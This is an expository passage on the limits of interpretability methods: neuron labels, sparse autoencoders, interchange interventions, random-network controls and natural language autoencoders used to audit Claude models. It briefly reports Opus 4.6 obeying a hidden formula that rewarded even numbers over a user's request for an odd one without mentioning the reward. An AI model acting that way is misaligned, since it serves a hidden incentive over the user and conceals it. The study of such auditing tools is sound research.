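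Some labels missed part of what the neuron responded to. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responded about as strongly to "drastic", "enormous" and "profound" as to their opposites. GPT-4 had apparently seen examples from one end of a scale and labelled only that end. The researchers inspected 100 labels with missed cases and found at least six where the neuron also fired on antonyms. Most of the missed cases, however, belonged to some other coherent concept unrelated to the label.

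Huang and colleagues then tested for causal effect with interchange interventions, which copy neurons' values from one run of a network into another. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The capital of Canada is". If certain neurons carry the location, copying in their values from a run on another country should produce that country's capital. The team chose the neurons in three ways: by how well GPT-4's labels for the concept had scored, by how closely the neurons' activity followed the concept in the test sentences, and at random. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as the random ones. For numbers, they had more effect than the random ones but much less than those chosen by activity.

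That comparison shows that the network did contain the concepts. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that followed a concept most closely could account for 80 per cent of the causal effect. But that 20 per cent is still hundreds of neurons, and the team found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. The result counts less against the labels if one reads them only as claims about when a neuron fires. OpenAI had itself warned that the labels don't cover the effects of a neuron firing. A neuron that fires on full stops, for example, might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. Under Harding's criteria, such a label could show at most that the neuron carries information, and a researcher who wants to edit the model needs to know where the model uses that information.

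Ordinary English also makes labels harder to test. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark, so if the neuron doesn't fire on one, that could count as either an error or a success for the label. More than 30 per cent of the labels contain the phrase "related to", which is just as unclear about what they cover. Huang and colleagues would prefer explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, which would have definite meanings but be readable by fewer people.

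### The same neuron in different texts

Every label in this method depends on which texts the researchers ran through the network. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already shown how much this can matter for BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The texts that most strongly activated neuron 221 looked like song titles in one dataset and events with dates in another, and a further dataset suggested a third pattern. The neurons in the study showed 2.5 patterns on average.

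"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrowness of ordinary collections of text. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar activations, so the few that score highest on any measure are likely to resemble one another. A reader will see a theme in them whether or not the neuron responds to it in general. In a different collection, different sentences score highest, and the reader sees a different theme. Neuron 221 may have a single complicated meaning that includes all three patterns, but nobody could work that out from any one dataset.

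A label that holds only in one dataset is a more serious problem than a label with low recall, because more text from the same source would not reveal the error. The label therefore has to name the kind of text it came from, so "responds to song titles" should be "responds to song titles in this dataset" until someone has tested it on other text. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same problem with linear combinations of neurons, so replacing neurons with directions in activation space doesn't remove it.

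### What sparse autoencoders changed

Some directions are easier to label than most single neurons. Bills and colleagues adjusted directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL step by step to raise their labels' scores. The average score reached 0.718, higher than about 98.5 per cent of the neurons they had labelled. But they chose these directions for being easy to label, so the high scores are not evidence that the model uses them.

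Sparse autoencoders look for directions without consulting any labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction of length 1. Each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and nearly all are zero. A common way to train the network is to penalise both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths. The dictionary can have many more features than the activation has numbers, so concepts that share a neuron can each have their own feature.

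A language model still writes labels after reading the examples that activate a neuron or feature most strongly, and researchers often still score the labels by simulated activations. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), lists eleven studies that use such scores and only three that test labels by intervening on the model. Feldhus and Kopf say the field is moving towards causal tests, but that most automated measures are still correlational. They also note that a label's wording is sensitive to the prompt and the model that writes it, and they cite negative results in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. Researchers have also obtained interpretable features by applying sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights.

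### When features split or absorb one another

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary, a difficulty that neurons don't have. A small dictionary might have one feature for cities. A larger one might replace it with separate features for American cities, European cities and capitals. Researchers call this feature splitting. Each new feature's label may be accurate, but no single feature now corresponds to "the model's concept of a city", and neither dictionary has the right number of features. Lindsey and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they grouped several Texas features by hand.

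Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature remains, but it stops firing on cases where a narrower feature fires instead. The training penalty can cause this even when the model itself treats all the cases alike.

Suppose a model represents every city by adding a vector u to the activation, and adds a second vector v for Paris. Both vectors have length 1, and they are perpendicular. The activation for Tokyo is then u, and for Paris it is u + v. A dictionary with one feature for u and another for v represents Paris using both features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A dictionary with one feature for u and a combined feature along u + v can represent Paris with the combined feature alone, at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reproduce both activations exactly, but training penalises total strength, so it favours the second. In that dictionary, the "city"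 feature u is active for Tokyo but not for Paris.

A person reading the strongest examples of the "city" feature would see only cities and have no reason to doubt the label. But in a hypothetical test with 20 cities, the feature might fail to fire on five because more specific features have absorbed it. The label would have perfect recall, since the feature fires only on cities, but its precision would be 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. If those five were famous cities that account for 60 per cent of city mentions in ordinary text, precision on that text would fall to 40 per cent. The rate of absorption therefore depends on the text and on whether one counts cities or mentions.

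Absorption can also mislead a researcher who tests a concept by switching off its feature. Switching off the "city" feature wouldn't change how the model treats Paris, because the vector u reaches that activation through the Paris feature. The researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the fact that Paris is a city, when in this example it does. To test the concept properly, the researcher would have to remove u wherever it occurs, or find every feature that contains it.

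### What a statistical guarantee covers

Testing a label on more examples makes its measured quality more certain, and Yan, Oikarinen and Weng calculate by how much in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They studied methods that label neurons in image networks. These methods measure how well each concept in a fixed list matches a neuron's responses to a set of test images, then choose the best match. If the list is long, some concept may match well by luck.

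Their guarantee limits the effect of luck. Let n be the number of test images, |C| the number of concepts in the list, and δ the accepted risk of error. If the measure is the share of images on which the concept and the neuron agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured value for every concept is within

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true value. With 10,000 images, 1,198 concepts and a 5 per cent risk, r is 2.3 percentage points, so the true agreement of the chosen concept is at most 4.6 points below that of the best one in the list. Enlarging the list to 20,000 concepts raises r only to 2.6 points.

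Unfortunately, the share of agreement is a poor measure for rare concepts. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a neuron fires on 5 per cent of images and a concept appears in 0.1 per cent. They agree on 95.1 per cent of images, which sounds excellent. Yet the concept covers only 1.8 per cent of the neuron's firings, and a label predicting that the neuron never fires would agree with it on 95 per cent of images. Precision and recall are more informative but take longer to pin down. Of 10,000 images only about 10 would contain the concept, so for a single label the same kind of bound puts the measured precision within 43 points of the truth. (Yan and colleagues call this quantity recall, because they treat the neuron as the predictor and the concept as the thing to predict.)

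The guarantee assumes that the researchers drew the test images independently from the same distribution to which they apply the label, so it doesn't cover the kind of change that altered the meaning of BERT's neuron 221. It also compares only the concepts in the list, and the best of them may still be a bad description. Finally, it covers how closely a neuron's responses match a concept, not what causes those responses. Yan and colleagues mention a chest X-ray network with a neuron that supposedly detects cloudy areas in the lungs but responds to a hospital's markings. If the two nearly always appear together in the test images, the wrong label will match well and the guarantee will confirm the match.

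Yan and colleagues also measured how stable the labels from two methods are. NetDissect uses images in which people have marked where each concept appears, and CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained to match images with text. For each method, they drew 100 new sets of images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and labelled each neuron again with each set.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
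|---|---|---|---|
| NetDissect: how often the commonest label won | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| NetDissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
| CLIP-Dissect: how often the commonest label won | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

With NetDissect on ConvNeXt-Base, a neuron's most common label came up in little more than a quarter of the runs. A researcher who repeated the labelling with another set of images would usually get a different label. A stable label can still be wrong, because every set is drawn from the same collection of images and shares any peculiarities it has.

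Yan and colleagues use these repeated runs to give each neuron a set of candidate labels that includes the desired concept with a guaranteed probability. To guarantee this, they have to assume that the desired concept is in the list and matches the neuron better than every other concept by a clear margin. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no such concept.

Having people check the labels avoids relying on another model, but it is slow and still imprecise. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, chose to use three raters and 180 inputs per neuron. This cost about $2.20 per label, with an expected error of about 20 to 25 per cent in the resulting correlation. At that price, checking one label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000.

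### Several labels for one neuron

If one phrase can't describe a neuron, researchers can give it several. Feldhus and Kopf do this with a method called PRISM, and they suggest that a feature may represent different concepts at different strengths. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a deliberately broad description of the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. One language model breaks the description into separate conditions, and an algorithm groups those with similar meanings. Another language model then rewrites each group's label up to five times, checking after each attempt how well the label predicts the activations.

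The tests covered four layers in each of three open models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 labels, depending on the layer, while those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged 2.2 to 2.5. Rewriting raised the average score in every layer by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because each label is meant to fit its own group of examples rather than everything the neuron does. The number of labels also depends on how the algorithm groups the conditions, so it isn't a direct count of the concepts in a neuron. The method starts from the strongest examples in two collections of text, so it could miss patterns that only appear elsewhere.

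Adding labels usually raises recall, because each label covers more of the firings, but it can lower precision. For the invented neuron in the table, adding "internet platforms" to "days of the week" raises recall from 50 to 100 per cent and precision from 60 to 75. Precision would fall again if the test included phrases such as "Google is hiring", where the neuron would probably not fire. A single, more exact label, "a day or an internet platform after the word *on*", correctly predicts whether the neuron fires on each of the ten phrases, so it works better than the two broad labels together. Even this label would not fully describe the real neuron, which also fired in a sentence about a music class "every Wednesday evening" and in another about Philadelphia.

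## Explanations that fit too easily: many algorithms for one network, and random networks

A label for a neuron may fail because it covers only some cases. An explanation can also pass every test and still be weak evidence about a network if many rival explanations pass the same tests or an untrained network passes them too. Researchers have found both problems, the first in networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

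### Two algorithms for exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, then output 1 if both checks succeed. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check succeeds.

| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the first | Only the second | Output |
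|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms always give the same output, but an interchange intervention can distinguish them at a given place in a network by copying an internal value from one run into another. For example, we can run the network on 0, 0 and copy in the value from a run on 1, 1. If the place holds "at least one", its value and the output both change from 0 to 1. If it holds "only the first", both stay at 0.

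In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or. The network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They counted the explanations of the network that pass the usual tests.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task alone. The network has 18 connections, so there are at most 262,144 ways to keep some and delete the rest. They ran each circuit as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they worked layer by layer and listed every logic gate (a simple operation such as "and" or "or") that fitted a neuron's activations, given the gates already assigned to earlier neurons. This produced an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

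They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. They tried to match each algorithm's intermediate steps to every possible group of neurons and tested the matches with interchange interventions. Excluding redundant matches, 159 had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The stricter test therefore didn't show which algorithm the network used, or where in the network it was carried out.

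### How one neuron can have two meanings

Another of the team's exclusive-or networks shows how this can happen. One of its neurons has three levels of activation. It is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when exactly one is 1. To read the neuron as a yes-or-no value, a researcher has to choose a boundary, and there are two places to put it:

| Inputs | Activation | Boundary at 0.777 | Boundary at 0.987 |
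|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | below 0.777 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 0 | between the boundaries | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | above 0.987 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower boundary, the neuron means "not both", which is an intermediate step. With the higher one, it means "exactly one", which is already the answer, so the output neuron only copies it. Both readings fit the neuron's activity on every input, and each leads to several complete explanations of the network.

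Some of the explanations Méloux and colleagues count are not real alternatives to each other. Some of the 24 interpretations of one circuit differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that no input produces. Four of the 56 formulas for exclusive-or that they tried had a perfect match in the same network, but two of these use the same steps with 0 and 1 exchanged, so one has "not both" where the other has "both". A stricter count would be lower, but it would still include the two readings of the three-level neuron.

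The number of explanations also depends on the network's size and training. As the team increased the number of neurons per layer from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Large language models are larger than these networks and also perform more tasks, so it is unclear from these two trends whether they would have more or fewer explanations. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

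Papers on interpretability nevertheless often refer to "the circuit" for a task. In a large network, researchers can't list all the possible explanations, so they usually stop once they find one that passes their tests. This shows that the explanation fits, but not that it is the only one that does. Choosing the simplest candidate doesn't solve the problem, because several candidates in these experiments were equally simple.

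One possible response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. If someone wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so reliably will serve. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a model "really" looked up the state before the capital, because that person assumes that one account of the steps is right and its rivals are wrong.

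### The argument that there is one ideal explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that such an account exists. They call it the "ur-explanation", the idealised explanation of a model's behaviour on a set of inputs in terms of the structures the model has learnt. A researcher's own explanation should match it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least approximately true. They apply it twice. First, neural networks make accurate predictions about new cases, which would be a miracle if their internal structure did not correspond to anything in the world, so there is something in the network to explain. Second, if a researcher's explanation successfully predicts the activations in every layer, and these activations meet Harding's criteria for representation,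 that success would be a miracle unless the explanation approximately matched the ur-explanation.

They then conclude that ur-explanations are unique. This doesn't follow from the earlier steps, which show at most that a successful explanation is close to the truth. Two successful explanations could still disagree. For example, Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

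The disagreement depends largely on what an explanation has to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require it to match the activations at each layer, but the interpretations of the exclusive-or network can ignore some neurons and reduce the activations of the rest to 0 or 1. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, both readings of the three-level neuron are incomplete, and a description with all three levels would be better than either. Many of the rival explanations might be partial versions of a single, more detailed explanation.

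But this standard is hard to apply to a short explanation. The only description that matches the activations exactly is a record of every arithmetic step, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree is not a good explanation. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, and they say the best choice depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. A network can therefore have many good short explanations even though it has only one complete history of activations, so two researchers trying to explain that history may produce different accounts.

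The other difference is that there is little success to explain in these networks. The no miracles argument starts from success on new cases, but an exclusive-or network has only four combinations of inputs, apart from some added noise, and was trained on all of them. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large language models, but they argue that anyone who believes they don't has to show why the problem would disappear.

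### When the translation does the work

All the explanations of the exclusive-or network used a simple translation between activations and concepts, in which each concept belongs to particular neurons. Other researchers allow more complicated translations, because networks often spread a concept over many neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be as complicated as one likes, almost any algorithm that solves a task fits almost any network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

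- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would lead the network to give it.
- The network is large enough to assign each step of the algorithm to its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
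- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some translation always gives the algorithm perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The proof builds the algorithm's computation into the translation. Because each activation identifies its input, the translation can map it to the values that the algorithm's variables would have on that input. A swap then creates a combination of values that no ordinary input produces. The network's normal behaviour doesn't determine how to translate this new combination back into an activation, so the translation can map it to any activation that leads to the algorithm's answer.

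In the earlier example of a network that adds x, y and z, the original input is 1, 2, 3 and the source of the swap is 6, 3, 1. A researcher who believes that the network first computes x + y expects 12 after the swap, and one who believes that it first computes y + z expects 5. If there are no limits on the translation, each can build one that sends the swapped state to an activation for the number they expect. Both would report a perfect score without having learnt how the network adds.

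The theorem proves only that such a translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could find one by training. They compared translations that assign concepts to single neurons, linear translations that rotate the space of activations, and nonlinear ones computed by a second neural network.

In one set of experiments, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first person named is also the giver. Researchers tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the larger ones learn the task. With a nonlinear translation, the algorithm was 100 per cent accurate on models of every size before any training, when their weights were random. An untrained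 model can't do the task, so the knowledge must have come from the translation. These models don't meet the theorem's last condition, which suggests that the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

With a linear translation, the score was nearly perfect only for the fully trained model and otherwise roughly followed the model's progress on the task. The team found a similar pattern in a small network trained to detect whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The most complicated translation scored over 80 per cent on a random network, and the scores of simpler translations improved with training.

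The practical results are less extreme than the theorem. For one of the three algorithms tested on the small network, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every translation, probably because even the nonlinear translation was not flexible enough. A translation trained on sentences with one set of names also had low accuracy on sentences with other names, apparently because it had learnt facts about particular names. New sentences that reused the old names would not have exposed this, so the test inputs should differ from the training inputs in whatever way should not matter according to the explanation.

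### What justifies a simple translation

The obvious solution is to allow only simple translations, and most researchers allow only linear ones. This rules out the construction in the proof, but it assumes that networks store concepts as directions or flat subspaces. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this assumption because the linear scores in their own results followed the model's performance, but they say they can't turn the intuition into an argument. They recommend deciding case by case. A linear translation is sensible if there is reason to think that the network stores the concept linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh accuracy against complexity, and there is no agreed rule for doing so.

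In Othello-GPT, adding a fixed vector for "mine" changed the network's predictions correctly, which is a reason to think it stores that concept linearly. A linear translation can also work when a network arranges numbers on a circle or helix, because it can pick out the plane that contains the circle, and a swap can then copy a number's position in that plane. If a network stored a concept in a more intricate way, a linear method would miss it, and the researcher might wrongly report that it was absent.

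Requiring simple translations makes it harder for a method to find algorithms that a network doesn't implement, but several algorithms may still fit the same network. All 159 matches in the exclusive-or network, for example, used groups of whole neurons, which is an even stricter rule than linearity.

### Controls with nothing to find

Even without a rule for how flexible a method should be, researchers can measure the effect of its flexibility by applying it where there is nothing to find. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed this control for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy but also gets 93 per cent of arbitrary labels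 right, most of its success could be memorisation. A simpler probe that scores 95 and 70 per cent would be better evidence that the network represents parts of speech, despite its lower accuracy on them.

The study of helices in language models used a similar control: when the helix was fitted to numbers in shuffled order, it no longer worked. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers have since applied Hewitt and Liang's method, first used on probes, to interventions. They also say that the debate about how complex a probe should be was never settled, so even with the control, researchers still have to judge which methods to use.

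A second control keeps the method but replaces the trained network with a random one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features. The automated scores did not distinguish the features of trained transformers from those of random ones. A random transformer has learnt nothing about language, so a good score for a feature's label does not by itself show that the model has learnt the concept in the label.

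A likely reason is that a random network scrambles its input without destroying it. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different activations for different inputs. The activations therefore still contain the words, and a sparse autoencoder could find a feature that fires on "Tuesday". The label "the word *Tuesday*" would be correct, and its high score would be justified. Someone who then reads the label as a discovery about what the model learnt is projecting.

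A third control keeps the trained network but makes part of the sparse autoencoder random. An autoencoder's encoder sets how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one of these halves stays frozen at random values. When reconstructions replaced the real activations, autoencoders with either half frozen harmed the language model's predictions only modestly more than fully trained ones did. A "soft-frozen" decoder, which restricts the directions less, did about as well as a standard trained autoencoder. Full training also gave only a small advantage when a probe could use only a few features to recognise a property of the text.

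These results show that good reconstruction is weak evidence for the particular directions in a dictionary, since the half that still learns can apparently adapt to much of what the frozen half gets wrong. Trained autoencoders usually did a little better, so their features may still be meaningful.

The controls give different verdicts on different scores:

| Score | Trained | Control | Does the score separate them? |
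|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange accuracy with a complex nonlinear translation (Sutter and colleagues) | Near perfect | Near perfect with random weights | No |
| Interchange accuracy with a linear translation (Sutter and colleagues) | Near perfect | Lower until the model learns the task | Yes |
| Automated scores for sparse autoencoder features (Heap and colleagues) | Similar | Similar with random weights | No |
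| Probing with a few features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) | Slightly better | Partly frozen autoencoder | Only slightly |
| Error of the nonlinear probe for Othello discs (Li and colleagues) | 1.7 per cent | Above 25 per cent with random weights | Yes |

### A test for projection

The controls suggest that a concept explanation must, at a minimum, fit the trained network clearly better than the same method fits a control. The two tests must match in everything that could improve the fit, such as the complexity of the translation, the number of candidate concepts and the number of settings the researcher tried. A researcher who searches 50 combinations of layer and intervention strength for the largest effect in the trained network should search the same 50 in the control. The relevant result is the difference between the two scores, so an accuracy of 80 per cent on the trained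 network and 10 per cent on the control is more convincing than 99 per cent on the trained network and 98 per cent on the control.

The choice of control depends on the claim. A network with random weights is the natural control for the claim that a network learnt a concept. Arbitrary labels are the control for the claim that a probe reads the concept from the activations, and an equal number of randomly chosen features is the control for the claim that particular features carry the concept. The labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons failed this last kind of test on most tasks.

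An explanation that fails the test may still be true. A trained model may well use the identity of the word "Tuesday", even though a random network also contains that information. But the score is not evidence for the explanation, so the researcher needs other evidence, such as an intervention that changes the trained model's output in a specific, predicted way.

A concept can pass the test without being the one the network uses. The nonlinear probe for "black" passes on Othello-GPT, although the network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours". To choose between two concepts that both pass, researchers have to find an intervention for which the concepts imply different outputs.

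## Natural language autoencoders: descriptions scored by reconstruction

If the translation between activations and concepts is flexible enough, an explanation can fit even a network that has learnt nothing. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a very flexible translation, in which one language model turns an activation into a few sentences of English and another turns those sentences back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and used it to look for problems in Claude models before release. Anyone can read the explanations, and some have led researchers to real faults. But training rewards an explanation when the second model can rebuild the activation from it, which can happen even if the explanation is false.

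### From an activation to English and back

The method uses three copies of the model under study. The first, the target, stays unchanged while researchers record its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The second, the verbalizer, receives a fixed request to describe an activation, which is inserted where the numbers for one word would normally go. It produces four or five short passages. The third, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the recorded one. It estimates the original activation from the passages, without access to the text the target was processing.

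If h is the original activation, z the explanation and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The team report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation. If guessing the mean every time gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70.

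Training has two stages. In the "warm start", Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model is presumably "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes new explanations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write ones from which the reconstructor can accurately recover the activations. The reconstructor continues to train on the same explanations. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

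The loss does not require z to be readable or related to the meaning of h. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE rose. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages it from moving far from that style. An explanation's fluency therefore comes from the training setup and is not evidence that the explanation is accurate.

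An NLA explanation also covers only a single activation at one position in one text. Explaining a whole conversation takes hundreds of words for every token, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Some of the best evidence for NLAs comes from editing an explanation and checking whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the larger Claude Opus 4.6 the same opening line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the next line with "rabbit".

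The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a vector Δ. They then added this vector to the target's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The team counted only about half of the attempts as successful, and some of the successful lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

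This shows that the reconstructor can turn English into a change that affects the target model's output. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because a vector that encodes "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning "rabbit". A useful control would be to add the same vector at a position where the explanation doesn't mention a rhyme.

A stricter test replaces the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, rather than adding a vector to the activation. This didn't change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The failure on Opus may therefore be due to the choice of layer, but the stricter test supports the explanation for only one of the two models.

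In another experiment, the edit did not contain the desired answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team edited the explanations to say that even numbers were "penalized" and added the resulting vector at the end of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

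### A fault traced to the training data

The language-switching case is more convincing because the confirmation came from outside the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In one conversation, the NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. When the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the coming answer long before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

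These NLA explanations led the team to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This doesn't confirm every part of the explanations. The explanations described the model as fixated on the user's "real" first language, but the model could instead have learned that this kind of question gets a Russian answer, which would fit the training data equally well.

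### How often the claims are true

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text that the target was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each claim in the explanations. The approximate share of correct claims was 64 per cent for themes, 28 per cent for named people, places or things, and 24 per cent for specific details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, one explanation of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that didn't appear in the passage.

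The team therefore advise reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because these claims are more often true. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but among false claims, deleting one related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. This suggests why false claims survive training. Naming the wrong Korean source, for example, still helps the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about Korean history.

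In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues found the same mixture of useful and unsupported content in explanations from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They gave a separate language model only the explanation and asked it which of ten passages came next in the original text. They also checked each claim in the explanation against the target model's input text.

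| Target model | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One of their examples shows how an explanation can be both useful and false. The text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then as two other names, all invented. But a reader would still learn that the passage reveals a person's real name, which would be enough to pick the right continuation from ten. The figures for unsupported claims may also somewhat overstate the NLAs' errors, because a correct statement about what the model expects next could count as unsupported if the text up to that point doesn't contain it.

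It's less clear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude NLAs, but Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. In either case, a rising FVE is no reason to expect fewer false claims.

### Starting from false descriptions

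If reconstruction doesn't depend on true claims, it should be possible to train an NLA that reconstructs well from false ones. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by having Claude write warm-start summaries that were related to each text but false. For a text about a Latin American textile workshop, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then trained this NLA and a normal one the same way, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge their claims on 1,000 new texts.

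| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed almost equally well, although the normal one made about eleven times as many plausible claims. If an explanation should fit clearly better than a control, an FVE of 0.70 is very weak evidence for an explanation's claims, because an NLA whose claims were almost all false reached 0.68.

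The false descriptions may have worked because they were partly true. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented the rest. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The reconstructor may also have learnt to use the false statements themselves. For example, if Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for texts about Latin American crafts, a mention of such a village indicates that topic.

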